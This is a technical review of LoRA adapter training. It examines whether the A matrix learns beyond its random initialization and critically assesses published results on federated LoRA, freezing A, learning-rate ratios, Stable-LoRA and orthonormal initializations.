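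A cosine of 0.95 between the trained A matrix and its starting value would fit the descriptions from all three teams. It corresponds to a displacement of about 33%, which is plainly an update. Two matrices that started from the same values and each moved this far in unrelated directions would still have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other, so they would also look alike across tasks. The teams disagree mainly about what to emphasize.

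Guo and colleagues describe the updates to A as "trivial but necessary" when explaining an experiment that compressed them. Accuracy on RTE was 87.88% with the A matrices compressed by about half, against 87.93% without compression. This suggests that much of the detail in A's updates was unimportant for that task, though a compressible update isn't necessarily small.

The optimizer may also matter. Guo and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for their main federated runs with standard LoRA, with a learning rate of 0.01 on RTE. If they trained the matrices in the cosine plots the same way, Adam could have moved A much further relative to B, so the plotted cosines might not apply to most LoRA training.

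None of these comparisons measures how much A's features changed, because the teams compared A's weights rather than its outputs on real inputs. The step-size calculation showed that those outputs could change a lot even if the trained A had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its starting value.

### How a shared start came to look like shared knowledge

Guo and colleagues interpreted the similarity between clients' A matrices as a sign that A learns general knowledge, while B learns what is specific to each client. Based on this idea, they built FedSA-LoRA, in which clients send only A to the server and keep B local. Ban and Ji describe similar reasoning behind HydraLoRA, a 2024 design that combines one shared A with several B matrices, each weighted by a gating score.

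The difficulty is that a shared start produces likeness without any shared learning. Suppose two matrices A₁ and A₂ begin at the same A₀ and each move by a displacement d perpendicular to it. Write ρ for the cosine between their two changes, A₁ − A₀ and A₂ − A₀. Then

cosine between A₁ and A₂ = (1 + ρd²) / (1 + d²)

At d = 0.1, the cosine is 1.00 if the two tasks changed A in exactly the same way, 0.99 if they changed it in unrelated ways and 0.98 if they changed it in opposite ways. It is always high because nearly all of it comes from A₀. Evidence of shared knowledge would have to come from ρ, which is calculated by subtracting A₀ from each matrix before comparing them.

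Changing the seed is the other way to separate the two explanations. If A held general knowledge that any run could find, different seeds should lead to overlapping row spaces. Ban and Ji tested this with separate tasks and with two federated clients, each holding 1,493 examples, and the similarity largely disappeared when the starting values differed. This rules out shared knowledge as the main source of the original similarity, but there could still be a small amount of it, since one common direction among eight would barely show on such a plot.

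Guo and colleagues also argue from theory that A is responsible for general knowledge. They derive that, in a linear regression model, the best A for a fixed B does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, whereas the best B for a fixed A does. But their formula for the best A is an inverse of B multiplied by ΔW, the weight change that the task requires. The best A therefore still depends on the task, and it differs between clients that require different changes.

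*Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* disputes the shared-knowledge interpretation and treats A as a random projection of the gradient. Its supporting lemma covers plain gradient descent. After a fixed number of steps at a small learning rate η, B is of order η, but A has moved by only order η² because its gradient contains B. Training A instead of freezing it therefore changes the product BA by order η³. Under Adam, A moves by order η, so the difference is of order η², which is larger. Both differences grow with the number of steps, so the argument suits the short bursts of local training in federated learning better than one long run.

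Ban and Ji tested the practical consequence by comparing what clients gain from sharing each matrix. They gave each of eight clients a different language task, trained LLaMA2-7B for ten rounds, and scored every client on all eight tasks using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Clients averaged 66.32 when they shared B and 44.30 when they shared A, which suggests that A did not carry most of the transferable knowledge.

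FedSA-LoRA averaged 90.43% on GLUE tasks in Guo and colleagues' own tests, against 89.33% for standard federated LoRA. But the method also lets each client keep a B suited to its own data, which could explain the gain even if A contains no general knowledge.

Another of Ban and Ji's arguments is weaker. In a multi-task model with one shared A, they found that A's gradient was close to zero and called this "lazy learning". But under Adam, a small gradient doesn't by itself imply small steps. The shared matrix's gradient is a sum of parts, one for each matrix paired with it, and they found that these parts conflicted more often when the shared matrix was A than when it was B. Such conflicts help explain why A's gradient was small, but under Adam they would slow A down mainly if they also made the gradient change sign from step to step.

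### No measurements across ratios

No published study appears to have recorded how far A moves, or how much its features change, as the learning-rate ratio λ varies. The comparisons above used standard LoRA rather than a range of ratios, so they can't show whether a higher or lower λ would have moved A further.

*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* comes closest. Its split of the adapter's output, mentioned earlier, is exact:

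BAₜx = BA₀x + B(Aₜ − A₀)x

Dividing the size of the second, learned part by the size of the first gives a version of the feature change that weights each of A's r outputs by B. This weighted feature change was below 100% in the two Llama models with the standard start. It was above 100% with the paper's smaller start, but A did not necessarily move further in absolute terms, because its change was measured against smaller starting values.

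The paper's main ratio sweeps on Llama 3-8B wouldn't isolate the effect on A even if they tracked its displacement. They vary λ from 1 to 4,000 by changing only B's learning rate, with A's fixed at 10⁻⁵. With the standard initialization in a layer of width 4,096, a full step at this rate moves each entry of A by about 0.06% of its typical initial size. A thousand steps with random signs would displace A by 2%, and a thousand steps in the same direction by 64%, whatever the ratio. Any difference between ratios would have to come from B's effect on the direction of A's gradients.

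A separate diagnostic in the same paper did use ratios of 200, 1,000 and 2,000. It measured whether A's r outputs reinforce or cancel one another when an update to B combines them. In Llama-3.2-1B they mostly behaved like terms with random signs, while in RoBERTa-base they largely reinforced one another. But the calculation divides out the overall size of A's output, so it doesn't show how much training changed that output.

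### Checks for anyone reading adapter weights

The most useful precaution is to save the adapter before its first training step. Subtracting the initial matrix A₀ from the trained A separates what training changed from the random starting values. If A₀ wasn't saved, the random seed may be enough to regenerate it, provided the software version, hardware and order of random draws match the original run.

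The cosine between the trained A and the regenerated A₀ shows whether the regeneration worked. For r = 8 and n = 4096, an unrelated random matrix typically gives a cosine of about 0.006 in size, while the correct A₀ would give about 0.45 even after a displacement of 200%. If someone has rescaled or recombined the factors since training, subtracting A₀ from A no longer measures the displacement, but the overlap between their row spaces is unaffected.

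If A started from a uniform distribution, we can also check whether it moved without knowing the seed. In a layer of width 4,096, every entry starts between −0.0156 and 0.0156, so any entry outside those limits must have moved. A random displacement of 10% puts roughly 2 to 3% of the entries outside the limits. Even a random displacement of 1% would put around 80 of the 32,768 entries in a rank-8 matrix outside them. This test needs the original, unrescaled factors, and it doesn't work for a Gaussian start, which has no fixed limits.

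When two adapters start from the same unknown A₀, subtracting one trained A from the other cancels A₀. If their changes are unrelated and equally large, the norm of the difference is √2 times the norm of either change, so dividing it by √2 estimates how far each matrix moved. If training on both tasks moved A in a common direction, that shared part also cancels, and the estimate is too low.

Any claim that a direction in A is meaningful also needs a random baseline. One can run the interpretation procedure on A₀, and can also retrain on the same data with a new seed and look for the same direction. A direction that reappears well above chance is unlikely to come from the seed, though one that doesn't reappear may still be real, because different random rows can solve the same task in another way.

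Comparisons of the product BA also need a baseline. *VeRA* (2023) describes a method that keeps random A and B matrices fixed and trains only scaling vectors. The method's weight changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.002 with LoRA's, compared with −0.00008 between LoRA's changes and random matrices, so the similarity was small but apparently not just chance.

BA and its effect on real inputs are a better starting point than A alone for studying what the adapter does. Anyone who has A₀ can compute the exact split above for each adapted layer, using text from the intended use. If B(Aₜ − A₀)x is tiny compared with BA₀x, the layer's adapter is mostly a trained B applied to random features. If B(Aₜ − A₀)x dominates, changes in A account for much of what the adapter adds and are worth interpreting.

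## Experiments that freeze, swap or shrink A

If A's learning rate falls to zero while B's stays fixed, the ratio λ goes to infinity and A stays at its initial values. Training with a frozen A is therefore the extreme case of a high ratio, and it shows what a model loses when A cannot learn.

### Why a random A can be enough

Zhu and colleagues use linear regression to analyze freezing. In their setup, one layer has to learn a weight change Δ, and the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Without an adapter, the avoidable squared error is Tr(ΔΣΔᵀ), where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

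Suppose we freeze B at a random matrix U whose columns are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1. The adapter can now change the output in only r fixed directions. The best A is UᵀΔ, the part of the required change that lies in those directions, and it removes

Tr(UᵀΔΣΔᵀU)

of the error. For a random U this averages r/n of the total, or 0.2% when r = 8 and n = 4096.

If we instead freeze A at a random matrix Q with orthonormal rows, B receives the r numbers Qx and can send them anywhere in the output. Finding the best B is an ordinary regression of Δx on Qx. The solution and the error it removes are

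B = ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹

Tr(QΣΔᵀΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹)

Q discards most of the input, but B can partly reconstruct what is missing when the inputs are correlated. If the inputs vary in only r directions, B removes all the error. If they vary equally in every direction, B removes r/n of the error on average, the same as A did, so freezing A has an advantage only when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

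Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 goes further. It asserts that, for random Q and U, training only B gives an error at least as low as training only A, with high probability as n/r grows. This is too general. When n is large, r is fixed and the input variance is spread over many directions, the two formulas give approximately

(error removed by B alone) / (error removed by A alone) = v_task / v_mean

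Here v_mean is the average input variance over all directions, and v_task is the average over the directions that Δ uses, weighted by their share of the error. Suppose half the input directions have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.1, and Δ acts equally on all the low-variance directions and on no others. The ratio v_task/v_mean is then 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, so training A alone works much better. The published proof uses a trace inequality that fails in this example.

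The theorem's conclusion is still plausible for most fine-tuning. Gradient updates to a weight matrix are sums of terms gxᵀ, so the learned changes tend to lie along directions in which the matrix's inputs x vary a lot.

### Scores with one matrix frozen

Zhu and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, averaging scores over seven GLUE tasks. The uniform start is the usual one for LoRA's A.

| Matrices trained | Random matrix at the start | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
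|---|---|---|---|
| B only | A, orthonormal | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| B only | A, uniform | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| A only | B, orthonormal | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| A only | B, uniform | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| Both | A, orthonormal | 87.7 | – |
| Both | A, uniform | 87.2 | – |
| Both | B, orthonormal | 87.6 | – |
| Both | B, uniform | 69.3 | – |

Freezing A at rank 8 lowered the score by 0.3 points when A started orthonormal and did not lower it when A started uniform. Training only B at rank 16 has as many trainable parameters as training both matrices at rank 8, and Zhu and colleagues report that it outperforms standard LoRA. It did beat the 87.2 scored by training both matrices from a uniform A, but training both from an orthonormal A at rank 8 scored 87.7, slightly more than training only B at rank 16. Scores on the smaller tasks varied by one or two points between runs, so all of these differences are weak evidence.

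Training only A did worse than training only B, mainly on two tasks. With orthonormal initialization at rank 8, A alone scored 58.7 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), compared with 67.5 for B alone. On RTE, A alone scored 77.1 and B alone 82.8. On MNLI, however, A alone reached 90.3% and B alone 90.1%.

Training both matrices from a uniform B also failed, so freezing probably did not cause the very low averages with that initialization. B's random entries may have been too large for the learning rate. The usual formula sets their range from the number of inputs a matrix receives, which is only r for B, so its entries would start about six times larger than in the orthonormal version.

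The results for larger models are less clear. After instruction tuning of Llama-2-7B, the reported MMLU average is 45.36% for training B alone at rank 32 and 44.76% for training both matrices. But training B alone scores lower in all four subject groups that make up the average, so at least one printed number must be wrong. At rank 64, training B alone reached 46.46%.

### Frozen A across clients and tasks

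Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, froze A to avoid an averaging error. In federated learning, the server usually averages the clients' A matrices and B matrices separately, and the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. For example, if one client has A = 1 and B = 1 and another has A = −1 and B = −1, both have learned BA = 1, but averaging A and B separately gives BA = 0. If every client keeps the same frozen A, averaging the B matrices also averages the products exactly.

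In a federated-learning experiment, three clients fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. When the clients had similar data, freezing A gave 87.13% accuracy on MNLI and 86.31% on QQP, compared with 86.90% and 84.47% for standard LoRA. When their data was very different, MNLI accuracy over 20 runs averaged 85.05% with a frozen A and 82.03% with standard LoRA. Standard LoRA's results had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so some runs probably failed badly. The gap was larger when the clients added noise to protect their data, with accuracy of 78.81% for a frozen A and 39.46% for standard LoRA. Noise in both factors creates an extra term when they are multiplied, and freezing A eliminates it.

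These gains reflect how clients combine and protect their updates, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training. For the comparison on very different data, Sun and colleagues also searched different learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.1 for standard LoRA and from 0.1 to 1 with A frozen. Freezing A therefore came with a maximum learning rate for B that was ten times higher.

They also prove that standard LoRA follows the same path as LoRA with a frozen A if the multiplier α grows without limit and the learning rate falls to compensate. B's smaller steps still matter because α amplifies them, but A's steps become negligible relative to its random starting values. Under Adam, raising α is equivalent to raising the ratio λ, so a high enough λ should have the same effect.

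*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison outside federated learning. It compares trained and frozen A matrices in adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The adapters were trained on ten tasks, with 1,000 examples per task and three random seeds. Average accuracy was nearly identical, and the largest difference on any task was about 2 points, on the sentence-completion task HellaSwag.

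Their A matrices started from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/r, where r is the rank. In a layer of width n = 3,072, this is larger than the usual 1/√n for any rank below about 55. When A starts larger, training changes it less relative to its initial size, so at ordinary ranks this setup would make trained and frozen A more likely to give similar results.

However, the average size of BAx was similar across adapters only when each task trained its own A. When all the tasks shared a frozen A, it varied so much that Fleshman and Van Durme had to standardize it before using it to choose between adapters. Training A may have evened out these sizes, though B and the learning rates also differed between the two groups.

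### When freezing A costs accuracy

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training B alone lost the most accuracy relative to standard LoRA on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from several camera locations. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on photographs from one location and tested it there and at other locations. On new photographs from the training location, standard LoRA scored 87.33%, while training B alone scored 79.88% at rank 8 and 80.48% at rank 16. Full fine-tuning scored 95.05%. At one of the unseen locations, standard LoRA scored 41.36% and training B alone scored 16.59%.

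The rank-8 adapter with a frozen A underfit the task, classifying only about 81% of its training images correctly. Its training and test accuracy differed by just 0.91 points. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for square layers, training only one of the two matrices lowers an upper bound on the difference between training and test error by a factor of √2. A small difference was little help here because both accuracies were low.

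Freezing A also hurt summarization. On the news dataset XSum, BART-large, a text-generation model, had a ROUGE-1 score of 42.91 when only B was trained at rank 16, compared with 43.78 when both matrices were trained at rank 8. Training only A gave 42.37. In Sun and colleagues' rank comparison, standard LoRA reached 87.43% on MNLI at rank 16, and the frozen-A version reached 85.82%. That loss is harder to interpret because the frozen-A version scored higher at rank 8, 87.04%, with fewer features.

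### What success with a frozen A proves

If a model scores as well with A frozen as with A trained, A didn't need to learn to reach that score, but it may still learn when it is trained. On MNLI, training only B reached 90.1%, training only A reached 90.3% and training both reached 90.4%. If the first score proved that A doesn't learn in ordinary LoRA, the second would prove the same about B.

In *LoRA-DA*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) derive a data-based initialization for A on the assumption that A will stay frozen. They then apply it to standard LoRA because, they say, the two methods have similar accuracy and training behaviour. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the training behaviour is similar. (They also wrongly credit the original LoRA paper with LoRA+'s finding that B benefits from a higher learning rate.) The method may still work well. They report average gains of about 1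 point over earlier initialization methods on text generation, which suggests that a well-chosen A can be better than a random one.

### Starting B at random instead

When B starts random and A starts at zero, A has to learn every feature it provides. In the RoBERTa-large comparison by Hayou and colleagues described earlier, this setup still scored within about 1.2 points of the random-A start on MNLI.

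The results on Llama models were similar but less pronounced. TinyLlama, trained to predict Wikipedia text, had a higher best learning rate and a lower prediction error with a random A. For Llama-7b, a random A gave slightly higher accuracy on MMLU after instruction tuning and on GSM8K, with two seeds per setting.

Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two initializations on MNLI, with 90.4% for an orthonormal random A and 90.3% for an orthonormal random B. Hayou and colleagues suggest that the learning rate used there may not have suited each initialization. The size of B's initial entries may also explain the discrepancy. An orthonormal B for RoBERTa-large has entries of about 1/√1024, or 0.03, whereas Hayou and colleagues scale B's entries like 1/√r, which would be about 0.35 at rank 8 if the constant of proportionality is 1.

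That elevenfold difference matters because, under Adam, the runs available from a random-B start depend on α × σ_B² / λ. Making B's start eleven times smaller makes the same runs available as raising λ by a factor of 128. Zhu and colleagues may therefore have given B much of the benefit of LoRA+ without changing its learning rate. If so, part of the reported difference between the two starts comes from scale.

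### Shrinking A during training

In *Stable-LoRA*, Wu and colleagues try to make A's learned changes outweigh its random initial values, which is the opposite of freezing A. They argue that practical learning rates are too low for this to happen by itself, and that the initial values then distort learning throughout training.

Wu and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen-2 0.5B, has a width of 896. With the common uniform initialization and input entries of size 1, A's initial output is about 0.58. A perfectly aligned step adds 0.045 at their lowest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 0.72 at their highest, 8 × 10⁻⁴. At most of their rates, one step adds less than the initial output, but aligned steps accumulate, and four of them at 2 × 10⁻⁴ would exceed it. Wu and colleagues do not measure A's output, so they do not show whether the initial output or the learned change was larger in their runs.

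Their evidence is the plot of matrix norms mentioned earlier, in which A's norm stayed nearly level and never fell below its starting value. A level norm is only weak evidence that the updates to A were small. Small updates to A also fit poorly with their own theory, in which Adam's updates to individual entries are the same size for A and B.

*Stable-LoRA* uses δ₁ for B's contribution and δ₂ for A's, the reverse of LoRA+. It also states that A's initial entries have a variance of 1/n, but gives their range as −1/n to 1/n, which would make them about 50 times smaller at this width. If they started that small, even random-sign steps at the lowest learning rate would have raised A's norm by about 70% over the 1,000-step run. The curve is level, which suggests that the range is a misprint for ±1/√n.

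Stable-LoRA begins with the usual random A and shrinks it slightly at each early step:

A ← (1 − κ)A − (the usual update)

Wu and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.0005 to 0.005. They call it λ, but it is unrelated to the learning-rate ratio. Shrinking stops permanently once ‖A‖/n is no larger than ‖B‖/m, where m is the number of outputs. If it continued for 1,000 steps, the random part would fall to 61% of its original size at the lowest κ and below 1% at the highest. Removing the stopping rule made little difference to accuracy.

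Shrinking A has much the same effect as lowering λ, for the same reason that a smaller random start does. Multiplying A by a factor p during training at equal rates corresponds to a ratio of p², so halving A is like setting λ to 1/4. Halving A also halves what the adapter has learned so far, but the adapter has learned very little while B is near zero. After 1,000 steps at κ = 0.001, p would be 0.37 and the equivalent ratio about 0.14.

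Stable-LoRA and LoRA+ therefore pursue stable feature learning in opposite ways. The LoRA+ learning rates keep the random part of A's output relevant, while Wu and colleagues want the learned part to dominate.

They compared the methods on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using rank 8 and adapting the query and value matrices. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Standard LoRA | LoRA+, λ = 4 | Stable-LoRA |
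|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 61.94% | 62.55% | 64.01% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 71.90% | 71.36% | 72.52% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 81.11% | 81.02% | 81.95% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 83.53% | 83.42% | 84.03% |

LoRA+ beat standard LoRA only on the smallest model. Wu and colleagues say they searched over the learning rate and over multipliers on BA from 2 to 64. If they did this for every method, LoRA+ added little that was new, because a run at λ = 4 matches a run at equal rates with a multiplier four times larger, apart from the effect of weight decay. In that case, the differences between the LoRA+ and standard LoRA columns, from −0.54 to +0.61 points, may be mostly noise.

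Stable-LoRA's gains of 0.5 to 0.8 points on the three larger models are not much bigger than that. Stable-LoRA also had an extra setting to tune, κ. Wu and colleagues report the best of four κ values and the best of three runs, and the datasets had no validation sets for making those choices. The 2.1-point gain on the smallest model is harder to dismiss. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.72% to 74.37% after 3,000 steps with κ = 0.0005, but only to 72.02% with κ = 0.002.

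If these gains are real, they probably come from the timing of the shrinkage. Wu and colleagues argue that tuning the multiplier cannot fix A's random start, because the multiplier does not appear in their stability condition. But the learning rate does, and a lower multiplier allows a higher learning rate. Starting with A at half its usual size is equivalent to keeping the usual start, dividing the multiplier by four and doubling both learning rates. The search for standard LoRA already included many such combinations, but it could not include an A that starts large, when B's training depends on A's features, and shrinks later.

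### Orthonormal starts in reinforcement learning

Some methods replace the random A with directions from the pretrained weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, tested this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each of the model's answers. They initialized B to zero and A with orthonormal input directions from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. Their LoRA-RLPO version uses the r directions to which the matrix responds most strongly, and LoRA-RLMO uses the r to which it responds least.

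After 500 training steps at rank 16, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 65.03% on five mathematics benchmarks with the strongest directions, 63.76% with the weakest and 62.40% with the random start. PiSSA, an earlier method that uses the strongest directions but scales them by their singular values and starts B away from zero, collapsed to 4.57%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 35.96% with the strongest directions and 30.39% with the random start.

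The 1.5B comparison is noisy. The largest gain, 5.4 points, was on MATH500, where the random start's score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. On two of the three competition benchmarks, the gain was about one problem out of 30.

The theory behind the method does not explain why an orthonormal start should help. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning by a quantity proportional to the spectral norm of I − A₀ᵀA₀. They show that this norm is at least 1 and that orthonormal rows achieve the minimum. But so does any A₀ whose singular values are all at most √2, including A₀ = 0, with which nothing would train. The usual Gaussian start also meets this condition at rank 16 and width 1,536, where its singular values lie between about 0.9 and 1.1.

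One of their control experiments raises a similar doubt. To separate the effect of orthonormality from the choice of directions, they built A by applying a Haar wavelet transform to a random Gaussian matrix and making the rows orthonormal. The standard Haar transform is a rotation, and rotating a Gaussian matrix doesn't change its distribution. This A therefore selects random directions just as standard LoRA does, and its rows differ only slightly in length and angle. It still beat standard LoRA on most of the benchmarks. Better features can't explain that, so noise or a difference in the scale of A₀ seems more likely.

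The experiment is more informative about how far A moved. Zhang and colleagues found that a high share of A stayed within its initial pretrained directions throughout training. Their settings made this almost inevitable. An orthonormal A at this width has entries of about 0.026, and the learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and decayed along a cosine curve. Over 500 updates, A could move by at most about 10% of its initial size, even if every step had the same sign. Steps with random signs would move it by about 0.5%. If each training step involved four optimizer updates, as the batch sizes suggest, these figures would be 39% and 1%.

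Here A's entries stay close to their initial values, whether or not those values are random. This may be why the choice of initial values matters so much, since training has little opportunity to replace poor directions with better ones. A's output could still change considerably. One perfectly aligned step changes it by about 1.5%, so hundreds of such steps would change it by several times its initial size.

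### Putting the initial A back

The experiments so far all change how the adapter trains. None of the teams in this section reports resetting A to its initial value A₀ after training while keeping the trained B, but the one-output model from the infinite-width theory shows how much the results of that test could differ from those of freezing A.

If A is frozen from the start, B grows larger and fits the target perfectly. But if both matrices are trained to the target and A is then restored to its initial value, the adapter would keep about 1.6% of its output at λ = 1, 6% at λ = 16 and 62% at λ = 4096, with n = 4096 and sign-based Adam. By this second test, A's learning looks essential at equal rates and much less so at very high ratios.

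In a real network, restoring A₀ removes exactly B(Aₜ − A₀)x from each adapted layer's output. The rise in loss would show how much the model depends on A's learned change, but it would also include the effect of shrinking the adapter's output. A fair comparison would also measure the loss with the intact adapter scaled down by the same amount.

To test whether A's new features are better than random ones, we could freeze the trained A, reset B to zero and retrain B. The baseline would be another B trained the same way on A₀, the initial random A. On most GLUE tasks, a random A is already good enough, so the two would probably score alike however far A had moved. TerraIncognita would be a more revealing test, because B could not fit even the training images with a random A.
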